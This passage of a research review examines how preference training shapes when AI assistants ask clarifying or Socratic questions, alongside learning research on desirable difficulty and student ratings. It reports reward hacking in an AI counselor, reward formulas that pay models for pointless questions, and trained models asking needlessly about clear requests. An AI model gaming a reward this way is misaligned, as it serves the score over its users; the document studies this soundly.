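None of these datasets separates Socratic questions from other kinds, so the claim that raters disfavor them is inferred from results about clarifying questions. Raters may dislike Socratic questions more than clarifying ones, since withholding an answer may annoy users more than asking for missing information does. But a good Socratic question shows that the assistant understands the problem, while many of the clarifying questions in HH-RLHF showed that it did not, so raters may dislike Socratic questions less.

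The closest tests come from research on AI tutors. *MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) used 482 examples from real online math tutoring, each pairing a novice tutor's reply with an expert teacher's improved version. According to the researchers, the novices tended to give away the correct answer, while the experts used hints, Socratic questions and requests to explain a step. The researchers tested whether a reward model scored the expert's reply higher.

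Two general reward models that did well on a benchmark of ordinary chat chose the expert's response only slightly more often than chance. A small model trained on tutoring preferences chose it 84% of the time. Macina and colleagues suspect that a better chat response and a better teaching response are fundamentally different. But the general models seem to have given guidance almost no weight either way, since if they had consistently penalized it, they would have chosen the expert's response well under 50% of the time.

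Even this comparison may not isolate the difference between answering and asking. In *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation*, Petukhova and Kochmar (2026) point out that many of the novice replies were generic feedback such as "try again". In those cases, the reward models were comparing good guidance with poor guidance and barely distinguished the two.

Petukhova and Kochmar also had four annotators with graduate degrees in computer science or language technology compare replies to students who had made a math mistake. The annotators then discussed their choices and agreed on a ranking of what matters. They put factual accuracy first, identifying the mistake second, and guiding the student step by step with questions or hints third. They preferred such guidance to giving the solution unless guidance had already failed. In one example, a student needed help naming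 a five-sided shape. One reply asked the student to recall the right prefix, and the other was more encouraging but gave away part of the answer.

People can prefer guidance when their job is to judge teaching. A small reward model trained for this purpose agreed with human choices 74% of the time, more often than larger general-purpose reward models did. But the annotators were informed observers, not students, and what they consider good tutoring may be very different from what a student wants when finishing homework late at night.

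Training on expert approval doesn't guarantee good questions either. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained an AI counselor with a reward model based on the preferences of clinical psychologists. The reward model's score kept rising, but the counselor's score on a separate benchmark peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. The researchers mention stacked, multi-part questions as a habit that can become a problem when a model overuses it. Where asking questions is part of the job, training on approval might therefore produce too many questions or badly designed ones.

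Researchers have found a mild preference for advice over clarifying questions in one older dataset, and weak or conflicting results elsewhere. It is plausible that students would reject a Socratic question, since it delays what they asked for, but these data don't establish it. A direct test would show students a problem like the garden one while their homework is still due, and record whether they choose a worked solution or a reply that asks them for the equation. Neither tutoring study did this.

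## How training changes the questions models ask

Even a mild preference for answers could matter if training passes it on to the model. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) is usually cited for the claim that it does. The paper is about how people and language models establish common ground, the shared understanding that keeps a conversation from going wrong. Its results are more mixed than its abstract suggests.

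### Fewer follow-up questions, but not fewer clarifying ones

Shaikh and colleagues counted clarifying questions, acknowledgments of what the other person said (such as "I see"), and follow-up questions. A follow-up question, such as "Are you happy about the new position?", invites the other person to say more, so it differs from a follow-up offer.

The researchers took 100 human conversations from each of three collections: emotional support, English lessons, and attempts to persuade someone to give to charity. They had GPT-3.5 take the role of the supporter, teacher or persuader and write each of that person's messages from the conversation up to that point. GPT-4 then labeled which human and model messages contained these acts. On average, GPT-3.5's messages were 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain them.

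That figure averages drops of 64% in follow-up questions, 83% in acknowledgments such as "I see" and 85% in clarifying questions, so it doesn't measure questions alone. Clarifying questions were rare among people too. The English teachers asked them in 3.8% of their messages, and GPT-3.5 did so in 0.6%. In the same lessons, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions about as often as the teachers did.

Comparing a model with people doesn't show what caused the difference, so the researchers also trained a small open model, Mistral 7B, first on example conversations and then on preference pairs from a dataset called UltraFeedback, saving ten versions in each stage. Each version wrote replies for the emotional-support conversations. The researchers measured whether it asked questions and gave acknowledgments in the same places as the human supporters, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect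 agreement. Even when two therapists or counselors independently wrote the next message, their agreement on follow-up questions was only 36.

Training on example conversations had no clear effect on agreement. During preference training, agreement fell steadily, with an average correlation of −0.79 between training steps and agreement. This correlation doesn't measure the size of the decline. From the model before preference training to the final version, agreement fell from about 18 to 15 on follow-up questions and from 12 to 10 on clarifying questions, with wide margins of error.

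The model's replies also changed in how often they contained each act, but not always downward:

| Share of messages containing | Human supporters | Model before preference training | Model after preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A follow-up question | 27.9% | 20.0% | 16.0% |
| An acknowledgment | 12.9% | 12.1% | 19.1% |
| A clarifying question | 3.1% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

Of the three acts, only follow-up questions became rarer. Acknowledgments became more common, and the total for all three rose from about 33% to 36%. Clarifying questions were close to zero both before and after preference training, and their small increase is within the margin of error. Preference training therefore can't have caused the near absence of clarifying questions in this model.

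The researchers looked for a cause in the preference data. In UltraFeedback, 13.77% of the preferred responses contained a question, compared with 18.35% of the rejected ones. But an AI judge produced those labels, so the difference is not direct evidence of what people like. The researchers also counted clarifying questions together with offers and rhetorical questions, and they did not control for length or quality.

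A second, less-cited test in the same paper is more relevant to human approval. It used versions of the Llama 7B model that another team had trained on human feedback, including the HH-RLHF dataset, whose raters mildly preferred advice to clarifying questions. Follow-up questions fell from 15.2% of messages to 11.2% or 12.1%, depending on the training method. Clarifying questions barely changed, from 2.2% to 2.1% or 2.6%, but agreement with people about when to ask one fell from 14 to 5 or 7.

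Across both tests, preference training cut follow-up questions by a fifth to a quarter and made the timing of questions less human. It did not clearly change how often models asked what the user meant. Human supporters are a questionable standard for assistants in general, because the conversations tested were unlike most requests to an assistant. A person in distress may want to be asked about their feelings, but someone who wants a spreadsheet formula probably doesn't.

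Telling a model to ask more questions only partly fixed their timing. Shaikh and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5 to use clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgments as a trained therapist would, without overusing them. Follow-up questions rose from 11% to 42% of messages, well above the human rate of 28%. Their timing improved, with agreement rising from 12 to 26, but the few clarifying questions the model asked were timed slightly worse than chance.

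The effect of training varies among newer models. In *How Do LLMs Ask Questions?*, Jung, Mun and colleagues had models respond to posts from a Reddit forum and compared versions from different stages of training. OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 asked for information or confirmation less often after their later training, whereas Llama 4 Maverick did so more often. Later training combines several methods, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of preference training, but it does make it unlikely that the whole process always reduces questions.

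### Labels that count the next exchange

To remedy the problem with rating single replies, Zhang and colleagues proposed labels that score each reply by the share of users who end up with the right answer. To calculate that share, they create one simulated user for each accepted answer to an ambiguous question. If the model asks a clarifying question, each simulated user replies, and the model then answers the original question.

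If "football" could mean two things, a direct guess scores 1/2 and a good clarifying question scores 1. The researchers turn these scores into preference pairs and train the model on them in the usual way.

This training made models ask more clarifying questions. A model built on Llama 2 asked one in response to 12% of requests before the training and 56% after. For versions built on Llama 3 and Gemma, the share rose from about 40% to about 60%. Preference training can therefore increase or reduce questions, depending on which response the labels favor.

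The Llama 2 model's answers improved as well, from 21.3 to 24.3 on a 100-point measure that compares its answers with all the accepted ones. But it had hardly learned to recognize ambiguity. Its decisions to ask matched human judgments of which requests were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for asking at random at the same rate. The method also gives every meaning equal weight, however rare, so it favors asking more often than real users' requests would justify.

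Zhang and colleagues also tested which labels led to better questions, using models that always asked before answering. Training Llama 3 on the two-turn labels raised its answer score from 31.5 to 36.5, while using an existing reward model trained on ratings of single replies lowered it slightly to 30.9. Both methods raised Llama 2's score, but the two-turn labels raised it more.

An earlier method, *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024), rewards questions for what they reveal about a particular person. In its main example, someone asks for a pasta recipe without mentioning their diet or favorite sauces. GPT-4 writes an ideal answer using a profile of that person. The model in training asks a simulated version of the person up to three questions, and the researchers keep the conversations that make the ideal answer most probable. After two rounds of training, the new model's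 responses beat the original's on 72% of tasks. But training only on the questions made the model worse at answering, so the researchers had to include ordinary responses to make sure it still used what it had found out.

CollabLLM (Wu and colleagues, 2025) is a training method that rewards a reply for how much it helps the rest of the conversation. In *Reasoning While Asking*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested it against other approaches with simulated users who began with vague requests. On document editing, it scored 28.0 for similarity to the intended text, compared with 8.5 for an ordinary chat model. But it solved only 16.2% of math problems, while the ordinary model solved 21.3%.

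### Paying for useful questions

Several designs from 2026 more explicitly reward models for asking questions. They differ in what exactly they reward, and some side effects follow directly from the reward formulas.

Chen and colleagues give a bonus for questions only if the final answer is correct:

reward = S × correct × (1 + asked × E × H)

S is a fixed number of points, and "correct" and "asked" are each 1 or 0. H is another model's rating of how helpful the questions were, from 0 to 1. E rewards asking fewer questions and equals (N − n)/(N − 1), where n is the number of questions asked and N is the maximum allowed. If N is 5, E is 1 for one question, 0.75 for two, and 0 for five.

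The trained model solved 32.7% of the math problems, up from 15.2%. A version with no user to answer its questions solved 20.8%, so the user's replies contributed much of the gain. In document editing, the replies made almost no difference (41.4 with them and 41.1 without).

Chen and colleagues intended the model to answer clear requests directly, but their formula doesn't guarantee this. A correct answer earns S if the model asks nothing and 2S if it first asks one very helpful question. So a model that could have answered correctly without asking may earn more by asking first, unless the judge notices the question was pointless.

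A different approach gives points at every turn. Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, removed important details from math and medical problems and kept a list of what was missing. Their reward works as follows:

| What the model does | Before the last turn | On the last turn |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | −2 | 1 if correct, −1 if wrong |
| Asks about none of the missing details | −0.8 | −2 |
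| Asks about some of them | 0.8 | −2 |
| Asks about all of them | 1 | −2 |

A small Qwen model trained this way correctly answered 61.5% of the incomplete problems in the researchers' test, up from 33.2%. It obtained every missing detail before answering in 68% of cases, up from 21%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, obtained every detail first in only 12% of cases, though it still answered 57% of the problems correctly.

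But the small model also became more likely to ask questions about clear requests. On a separate set of tasks, it had always responded directly when nothing was missing, and after training it did so only 62.5% of the time. This is unsurprising, because every practice problem of this kind had something missing and the reward always deducted two points for an early answer. The published rates for clear tasks are all multiples of one-eighth, which suggests that there were very few such tasks, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

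Zhao and colleagues also trained a version to correct false claims in a user's message. It corrected all the false claims before answering in 89% of cases, up from 19%. However, in 46% of conversations it kept asking questions after nothing was left to resolve.

Asking about the right thing isn't enough if the user can't answer. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied reports of software bugs from which they had removed information. A model could question a simulated user before a coding agent tried to fix the bug. Their reward is the average of four scores between 0 and 1:

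reward = ¼ × (new + varied + answerable + relevant)

Questions score well if the report doesn't already answer them, they aren't generic or repetitive, the user is likely to know the answer, and they ask for information that tends to help fix bugs. A set of questions that fails an early check gets no credit for the later ones.

Without questions, the agent fixed 22.4% of the bugs. It fixed 36.8% with questions from the small trained model and 35.6% with questions from GPT-5. The difference between the two models is three bugs out of 250, but the small model asked an average of 3.0 questions and GPT-5 asked 5.1. When a program put unwanted spaces in a PDF, the small model asked for a screenshot, while GPT-5 asked whether the spaces came from the text or from an internal feature of the typesetting software. With questions from a version trained without the answerability score, the agent fixed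 24.4% of the bugs, barely more than with no questions.

Even when the reward covers the whole conversation, a model can learn to ask too few questions. In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), a model had to work out which object a user meant, which sometimes took two or three questions. Before training, it asked in 51.9% of the cases that needed no question and failed to ask in 73.9% of the ambiguous ones. One trained version asked in every ambiguous case and in none of the clear ones. But in one run with a standard training method, the model stopped asking second questions partway through training, and by the end it answered after a single question in 84% of the cases that needed more.

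### A reward for Socratic questions

The designs above all pay for questions that help the model find the answer. A tutor already has the answer, so it needs a different reward. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Direct Answering*, built one for science conversations with Chinese primary-school children:

reward = 0.4 × lift + 0.4 × engagement − 0.2 × directness

Lift is how much more demanding the tutor's reply is than the child's question. A judging model places both on a six-level scale from remembering to creating, and lift is the difference divided by 5. If the child asks for a fact (level 1) and the tutor asks for an analysis (level 4), the lift is 0.6. Engagement is scored from 0 to 1 on surface features such as analogies and rhetorical questions. Directness is the share of the answer's key terms that the tutor gives away, not counting terms the child has just used.

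When asked why plants need sunlight, the original model explained photosynthesis, while the trained tutor asked the child to imagine a plant kept in complete darkness for a week. Wang and colleagues tested their tutors on 30 questions, with a language model playing the child. A conversation counted as a success if the simulated child stated the main idea within four rounds and the tutor never used a key term.

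| Version of the tutor | Successful conversations | Conversations where the tutor gave away a key term |
|---|---|---|
| Told to be Socratic, no training | 30% | 30% |
| Trained on example dialogues | 50% | 27% |
| Then trained with the full reward | 43% | 23% |
| Then trained without the directness penalty | 63% | 13% |

Penalizing direct answers led to more of them, 23% compared with 13% without the penalty. Wang and colleagues think the penalty discouraged scientific vocabulary in general, including words that would have made good hints. But the test used only 30 questions, so the difference is three conversations and might not appear in another test.

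A more serious weakness is that a language model plays the child. The model already knows about photosynthesis, so a success shows that the tutor got it to say the right thing, not that a real child would have understood or remembered anything. Trials with students are needed to find out whether guided tutors improve learning. The experiment does show that developers can train a model to hold back an answer. It also shows that the available rewards are crude, since a tutor can earn points for engagement by adding rhetorical questions to its replies.

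### Guessing and over-asking in current models

Recent benchmarks penalize needless questions as well as bad guesses, much as OpenAI's written rules require an assistant to weigh both. On the benchmark by Ta and colleagues, where long messages and unhelpful questions lower the score, models fail in opposite ways:

| Model | Found the intended meaning | Questions per conversation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
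| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84% | 1.4 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79% | 1.2 | 0.66 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 2.1 | 0.44 |
| K2-V2 | 39% | almost 0 | 0.27 |
| K2-Think V2 | 74% | 4.1 | −4.24 |

K2-V2 almost never asked questions and usually misunderstood what the user meant. Llama 4 Scout was about as accurate as GPT-4.1 but asked nearly twice as many questions. K2-Think V2 asked the most, but its very low score comes mainly from how much text it produced.

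How a model asks questions also depends on the task and the user. Grok 4.1 Fast did fairly well on factual questions, but when it helped simulated shoppers choose a product, it asked almost three questions per conversation and did worse than if it had recommended something immediately. Qwen 3.5 Flash asked roughly one question when users cooperated and more than two when they contradicted themselves, but it found the intended meaning slightly less often with the second group.

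Every request in that benchmark is ambiguous, so it can't be used to test whether a model asks unnecessary questions. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests this with matched pairs of tasks. In one kind of task, a group is choosing an apartment and one of its preferences is unknown. The assistant should ask about the preference in the version where it would change which apartment is best, and choose an apartment without asking in the version where it wouldn't. In some other tasks, no option meets all the requirements, so the assistant should propose relaxing one.

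GPT-6-Astra made the right decision in 92.6% of 4,320 tasks. Of its 321 errors, 303 came in tasks where it should have just acted. It erred in 14% of those tasks, but in less than 1% of the tasks that called for a question or a changed requirement. Claude-5-Sonnet showed the same pattern, with 468 of its 551 errors in tasks where it should have just acted.

These results count against the idea that training on approval simply makes assistants unwilling to ask, but they don't prove that assistants ask too much in everyday use. Li and colleagues gave the models an explicit choice between acting, asking and relaxing a requirement, which users rarely do and which may have made asking more likely. Zhao and colleagues gave models incomplete problems without such a choice, and both Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 usually answered without getting all the missing details. Those models are also older, so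 the difference could come from the models, the tasks or the instructions.

More detailed instructions improved the results in a related test, where Li and colleagues spelled out exactly what each type of response should contain but left the problems unchanged. The share of pairs in which GPT-6-Astra got both decisions right rose from 77% to 98%. If the wording of a prompt can remove most of the needless questions, how often a model asks depends on the prompt as well as the training.

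### Offers at the end of a reply

Many of the questions assistants ask are follow-up offers. Jung and colleagues found that people on Reddit tend to ask for information in short, standalone questions, sometimes just "why". Models often put such questions inside or at the end of a longer response and use stock phrases like "Would you like to know more about…?" or "What do you think?"

The researchers did not count offers of further help separately, and they discuss offers to elaborate as a kind of request for information. Their category for suggestions, offers and requests covers much more than offers of further help. It became more common after later training in Llama 4 and Qwen 3 and less common in OLMo 2.

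Training on approval could be one reason models end replies with generic questions. Raters in HH-RLHF liked these questions, but later preference data are less consistent. Models could also learn the habit from example conversations or a company's instructions.

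## Learning research on difficulty and the feeling of learning

An assistant that asks a student to write the equation makes the homework slower and mistakes more likely. Long before chat assistants existed, psychologists used reading passages, paintings and physics classes to study whether such effort helps people learn. Their experiments show when difficulty leads to lasting learning, and that learners often can't tell when it does.

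### Performance and learning

Performance is what people can do during practice, and learning is what they can still do later or in a different situation. Either can change without the other. Bjork and Bjork (2011) describe research on motor skills in which people kept learning while fatigue held their performance down. In more recent experiments, people improved substantially during practice, but a delayed test showed they had learned little. A student who solves five garden problems in a row just after reading a worked solution may also have learned little.

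In *Introducing Desirable Difficulties Into Practice and Instruction*, Bjork and Bjork (2023) explain this with two properties of a memory. Storage strength is how well a person has learned something and how well it connects to other things they know. Retrieval strength is how easily they can bring it to mind right now. A hotel room number has high retrieval strength during the stay but little storage strength, so the guest can't recall it a month later. In their theory, recalling something adds more storage strength when it is hard to bring to mind. Rereading a solution a minute after the first reading adds little, because the solution is still easy to recall.

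Robert Bjork, who coined the term "desirable difficulty", lists several examples in *Desirable Difficulties Perspective on Learning* (2016), including spaced study, mixed practice and the use of tests as a way to learn. Researchers have proposed a different mechanism for each of the best-known ones:

- Retrieval means recalling something instead of reading it again. This may create more routes back to the memory, and it also practices what an exam will require.
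- Spacing means leaving time between study sessions. The learner forgets a little in between, so the next recall takes more effort and strengthens the memory more.
- Interleaving means mixing examples of different types. Neighboring examples then differ, which helps the learner notice what distinguishes them.
- Generation means producing an answer, or part of one, before seeing it. The learner has to draw on related knowledge, which may tie the answer to it.

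A Socratic question relies mainly on retrieval and generation. An assistant has less control over spacing and interleaving, because the student decides when to come back and which problem to bring.

### Rereading compared with recall

The best-known experiments on retrieval are by Roediger and Karpicke (2006), in *Test-Enhanced Learning*. They had 120 students read two short passages, one about the sun and one about sea otters. Each student then reread one passage for seven minutes and spent seven minutes writing down everything they could remember of the other, without feedback. Five minutes later, students remembered more of the passage they had reread (81% compared with 75%). After two days, they remembered more of the passage they had written down from memory (68% compared with 54%), and the same was true after a week (56% compared with 42%).

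In a second experiment, 180 students each spent four periods learning one passage by reading it or taking recall tests. Before leaving, they predicted how well they would remember the passage in a week, on a scale from 1 (not very well) to 7 (very well).

| What students did in the four periods | Recalled after 5 minutes | Recalled after a week | Average prediction for a week later |
|---|---|---|---|
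| Read in all four | 83% | 40% | 4.8 |
| Read in three, then took one test | 78% | 56% | 4.2 |
| Read in one, then took three tests | 71% | 61% | 4.0 |

The students who only read were the most confident and remembered the least a week later, even though they had read the passage about 14 times. The students who took three tests had read it only three or four times. In this second experiment, the test periods were twice as long as the reading periods, so its results alone can't separate the effect of recall from the effect of time. The first experiment avoids this problem because both activities took seven minutes.

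The early measurement favored the wrong method: after five minutes, both the test scores and the students' own impressions pointed to rereading. A delay of two days was enough to reverse the scores, but the students made their predictions before they could have noticed the change.

The students had to remember facts about sea otters from a passage they had already read, which is a different task from turning a description of a garden into an equation. The result therefore supports asking students to recall something they have studied, but it provides little evidence about asking them to work out something new.

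### What learners think helps them

Kornell and Bjork (2008), in *Learning Concepts and Categories*, expected interleaving to harm learning. They showed 120 students six landscape paintings by each of 12 little-known artists, for three seconds each. They showed each artist's paintings one after another for half of the artists, and mixed together the paintings by the other half. The students then had to say who had painted a set of new paintings.

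On the first round of the test, students identified 61% of the new paintings by artists they had studied in mixed order and 35% of those by artists they had studied one at a time. Mixing produced better results for 78% of the students, but when asked afterward which order had helped more, 78% said that seeing one artist at a time had been at least as good.

They gave this answer after a test that told them whether each choice was right. But they had not seen their scores for each order, and when the researchers asked some of them which artists' paintings had come in a block, their answers were hardly better than guesses. They seem to have judged by how studying felt. Six similar paintings in a row make an artist's style look obvious, and psychologists call this sense of ease fluency.

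*Interleaved Training and Category Learning* (Kang, 2023) reports that dozens of later studies have replicated the benefit of interleaving, with the same examples and the same amount of training in both conditions. Kang adds that learners' mistaken beliefs about interleaving can be hard to correct. The benefit depends on the material. A meta-analysis by Brunmair and Richter (2019) found a smaller advantage for mathematics problems than for paintings, and a disadvantage for lists of words.

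*Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) describes the experiment closest to an assistant's choice between answering and asking. The researchers randomly assigned students in introductory physics courses at Harvard to two groups for two classes, one on the balance of forces and one on fluids. In each class, one group listened to a polished lecture in which the instructor solved the sample problems. The other students first tried the same problems in small groups while the instructor asked questions and offered help, and then received the same full solutions. The groups switched methods for the second class.

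At the end of each class, the 149 students rated how much they felt they had learned and took a 12-question test written by someone who had not seen the teaching materials. They scored 0.46 standard deviations higher after the active classes than after the lectures, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 68th percentile. But they rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower after the active classes. They also rated the lectures as better teaching and were more inclined to want all their physics classes taught that way.

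Of the 17 students interviewed, 15 described the active classes as disjointed compared with the lectures, and 14 mentioned frustration or confusion. Deslauriers and colleagues think students took their struggle as a sign that they weren't learning. Students who knew more physics beforehand judged their learning somewhat more accurately, so the people who most need teaching may rate it least accurately.

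The students took the test right after class, so the experiment does not show how long the advantage lasted. Everyone also got a full solution, and explanations took up about half the time even in the active classes. The experiment therefore compared getting a solution with trying the problem first and then getting a solution. It does not show that students learn more from an instructor, or an assistant, who refuses to explain.

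It may be possible to change students' attitudes to difficulty. In a later course, an instructor gave a 20-minute talk near the start of the semester about these results and how misleading fluency can be. By the end, more than 65% of students said their opinion of active learning had improved, and 75% said the talk had helped. There was no comparison group without the talk, and some students might have changed their minds anyway.

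### Student ratings of teachers

Universities have used something like preference training on teachers for decades. Students rate their teachers at the end of a course, and many universities use the ratings to decide whom to hire and promote. If the ratings reflected how much students had learned, that would support using approval as a training signal.

Comparing teachers fairly is difficult because students usually choose their own. In *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, Carrell and West (2010) used records of 10,534 students at the United States Air Force Academy, which assigned students at random to instructors in compulsory courses. In introductory calculus, all sections had the same syllabus and exams, and each professor graded one question for every student in the course, so no one could be lenient to their own class. Students then had to take further mathematics and engineering courses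 that built on calculus, so the researchers could measure a calculus instructor's success by students' results in those courses as well as in calculus.

When Carrell and West ranked the instructors, better ratings went with better student results in calculus (a correlation of 0.36) but worse results later (−0.31). The instructor who ranked last for later results had the sixth-best ratings. Senior and more experienced instructors tended to have weaker results in calculus and stronger ones afterward. Carrell and West could only speculate about why. One possibility is that less experienced instructors kept closely to the material on the exam, which all the instructors had seen in advance.

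The differences between instructors were small, however. An instructor one standard deviation better than average raised calculus scores by only 0.05 standard deviations, or about 0.6% of the available points. The evidence that instructors who raise calculus scores harm later results is also weaker than the rankings suggest. The correlation between the two measures was −0.68 in the rankings, but only about −0.15 when calculated from the variances and covariance in the underlying statistical model, and the covariance was not statistically significant. By contrast, *Fear and Loathing in the Classroom* (Insler, McQuoid and colleagues, 2021), a similar study with randomly assigned instructors, found that instructors who raised scores on a common final exam also raised results in the next course.

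The finding about ratings has more support. In *Evaluating students' evaluations of professors*, Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari also used random assignment and results in later courses, at Bocconi University in Italy, and found that more effective teachers got lower ratings. Ratings also varied with the weather. In *Evaluating Methods for Evaluating Instruction*, Weinberg, Fleisher and Hashimoto (2007) found that ratings rose with students' current grades but were unrelated to learning once the study controlled for those grades. They suggest this is partly because students don't know how much they have learned.

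For a long time, the main evidence in favor of ratings came from courses with many sections, each taught by a different teacher but all taking the same exam. In 1981, Peter Cohen combined such studies and found a correlation of 0.43 between a section's ratings and its exam results. *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness* (Uttl, White and Wong Gonzalez, 2017) argues that this figure was mostly an artifact of very small studies. Most had ten sections or fewer, so their correlations could vary widely by chance. Two studies from 1953, with five sections each, found correlations of 0.89 and −0.80. Small studies are also more likely to be published if their results are impressive.

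Uttl and colleagues collected 97 studies comparing students' ratings of their teachers with how much the students learned. The average correlation was 0.23, which fell to 0.12 after correcting for bias from small studies. In the 34 studies that accounted for students' prior knowledge or ability, the corrected correlation was −0.06, with a margin of error that included zero. Overall, students did not learn noticeably more or less from highly rated teachers.

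Defenders of student ratings have questioned some of this research. One critique is *Judging the Credibility of Quantitative Student Ratings of Instruction Research* (2019), by Benton and Li of the IDEA Center, which provides rating forms to colleges. They object that Carrell and West asserted in their introduction, without citing evidence, that teachers can raise their ratings by inflating grades or cutting content, and they suspect that the study set out to discredit ratings. The criticism of the introduction is fair, but it doesn't explain why ratings and later results went in opposite directions. Students can reliably report some problems, such as an inaudible lecture, and Uttl and colleagues themselves accept that ratings are useful as feedback to teachers.

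A rating at the end of a semester comes much later than a thumbs-up, and usually after the student has taken several tests. If it still doesn't track learning, asking an assistant's users for approval later may not be enough. But training a model on a signal unrelated to learning would have no consistent effect on how well it teaches. Only a negative relationship between ratings and learning, such as the ones at the Air Force Academy and Bocconi, would push the model away from good teaching.

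### When difficulty does not help

Kornell and Bjork also designed a task in which mixing would fail. Students had to find the one word that completes six phrases, such as "____ cracker", "____ truck" and "____ arm" (the answer is "fire"). Students later remembered 34% of the answers when the six clues came in a row, but only 22% when clues for different words were mixed together, because they could hardly solve the mixed puzzles. Only 20 students took part, but the result illustrates the main condition for a difficulty to be desirable, which is that the learner can overcome it.

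Retrieval may have a similar limit. Roediger and Karpicke suspect that tests help most when they come soon after learning and students can answer a good part of the questions. Their own students recalled about 70% of the passage. But in a separate review, Roediger and Karpicke (2006) note that testing can help even when students do far from perfectly and get no feedback. Neither paper establishes how much students can fail before testing stops helping.

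Beginners often learn more from studying a full solution than from solving the problem themselves. In algebra experiments by Sweller and Cooper (1985), some students studied worked examples and then solved similar problems, while others solved all the problems themselves. The students given examples finished practice faster and made fewer mistakes on later problems of the same kind, but had little advantage on different ones. The usual explanation is that working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about, is very limited, so a beginner searching for a solution has little capacity left to notice the method. Barbieri and colleagues (2023) combined 55 studies in mathematics and found that worked examples improved results by an average of 0.48 standard deviations. The benefit was smaller when the examples came with prompts asking students to explain them, so adding questions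 to a good explanation can make it less effective.

As learners improve, worked examples lose their advantage over solving problems. Kalyuga, Chandler and colleagues (2001) found that inexperienced trade apprentices learned more from worked examples, but after further training they learned more from solving problems. Kalyuga and others call this the expertise reversal effect. Explaining something a person already knows takes up their attention without teaching them anything.

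Research on productive failure seems to contradict the advice to start with an example. Students first try a problem that nobody has taught them to solve, usually fail, and then get instruction that builds on their attempts. The failure may show them what they don't know and prepare them to see why the correct method works. Sinha and Kapur (2021) combined 166 comparisons from 53 studies and found that students who tried the problem first did 0.36 standard deviations better than students who had the instruction first. The benefit reached up to 0.58 in studies that followed the productive failure approach closely.

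Critics who favor worked examples argue that some of these studies changed more than the order of the two phases. Ashman, Kalyuga and Sweller (2020) changed only the order in two experiments with fifth graders learning about the energy efficiency of light bulbs. In both, the students who had instruction first did better on similar problems. With more complex material, they also did better on new kinds of problems.

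These results conflict less than the debate suggests. In Sinha and Kapur's own analysis, children in second to fifth grade, the age group that Ashman and colleagues studied, did better when instruction came first. Older students may know enough to make a useful attempt even when they can't finish it. In all of these studies, the students who failed got an explanation soon afterward. The productive-failure results therefore do not support an assistant that keeps asking questions while the student makes no progress.

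### Which questions an assistant should ask

The right response to the garden problem depends on what the student already knows. A student who learned to write such equations last week should benefit from being asked "How would you write the area as an equation?", because answering requires them to recall the method. A student who has never seen such an equation probably can't answer, so the assistant could give a worked example by solving a similar problem about a different garden and explaining each step, then ask the student to try the homework problem.

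An assistant could start by asking whether the student has solved similar problems before, because the answer would change what it should do. But students may misjudge what they know, so a short attempt at the problem would be better evidence. Researchers who build tutoring systems have long struggled with whether to give or withhold help, which they call the assistance dilemma.

After a failed attempt, the assistant should explain the solution. It could give a more specific hint first, but the Harvard students who did better on the test got a complete solution every time. Explaining right away makes more sense when the student lacks the background, when the material has many parts that can only be understood together, or when the person wants help with a task, such as planning a flower bed, and doesn't want to learn the algebra.

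Learning research gives no reason to expect that the other questions assistants ask will help students learn much. Answering "Would you like a summary?" requires no recall, and the summary may add to the student's feeling of fluency. Offering another problem to try would be more useful, especially a few days later, when the student has begun to forget the method.

Students may not approve of an assistant that teaches this way. The Harvard results suggest that they would feel they had learned less from attempting a problem and then seeing the solution than from seeing the solution alone, even when they had learned more. So asking users "How much did you learn?" would not fix the approval signal, and a developer who wants an assistant to teach well would need to test what students can do later. However, none of these experiments involved an AI assistant, and a student bored with a chatbot's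 hints can get the answer elsewhere in seconds, more easily than the students in the physics class could.

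## Experiments in which people use an assistant and then lose it

Researchers test whether using an assistant leaves people less able to manage alone by randomly assigning them to practice with or without it, then giving everyone the same test with no assistant. Most of these experiments compare people who had an assistant that gives answers with people who had no assistant, so they test the effect of AI help but not whether giving answers has a different effect from asking questions.

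### Fractions and reading questions

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, such as (3/4 − 1/2) × (1/3 + 1/6). About half of them had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given the model each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the correct answer immediately. Everyone then did the last three problems without the assistant. Participants could skip any problem, and anyone who got one wrong saw the correct solution.

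On the last three problems, people who had used the assistant solved 57% and skipped 20%. The control group, which never had an assistant, solved 73% and skipped 11%. But the groups are hard to compare because the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems. People who were bad at fractions failed that requirement in the control group, but could meet it in the AI group by copying answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 25% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group.

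In the extreme case where none of the excluded people would have solved any of the last three problems, both groups would have averaged about 55%, and the difference would disappear. Liu and colleagues point out this problem and designed a second experiment to fix it.

This time, 667 people first did three easy problems without help, and the researchers excluded people based only on those results and the attention check. This removed about 12% of the AI group and 13% of the control group. The researchers also gave the control group a sidebar with worked examples that everyone had already seen, and took it away before the test, so that both groups lost something from the screen. The difference in problems solved shrank to 6 percentage points, or roughly one more unsolved problem for every six people. It was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping was not.

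The third experiment used reading questions like those on the SAT, an American college admissions test. Participants read two short texts that disagreed, for example about whether esports are sports, and chose how one author would respond to the other. They answered five questions with or without GPT-5, then three more alone.

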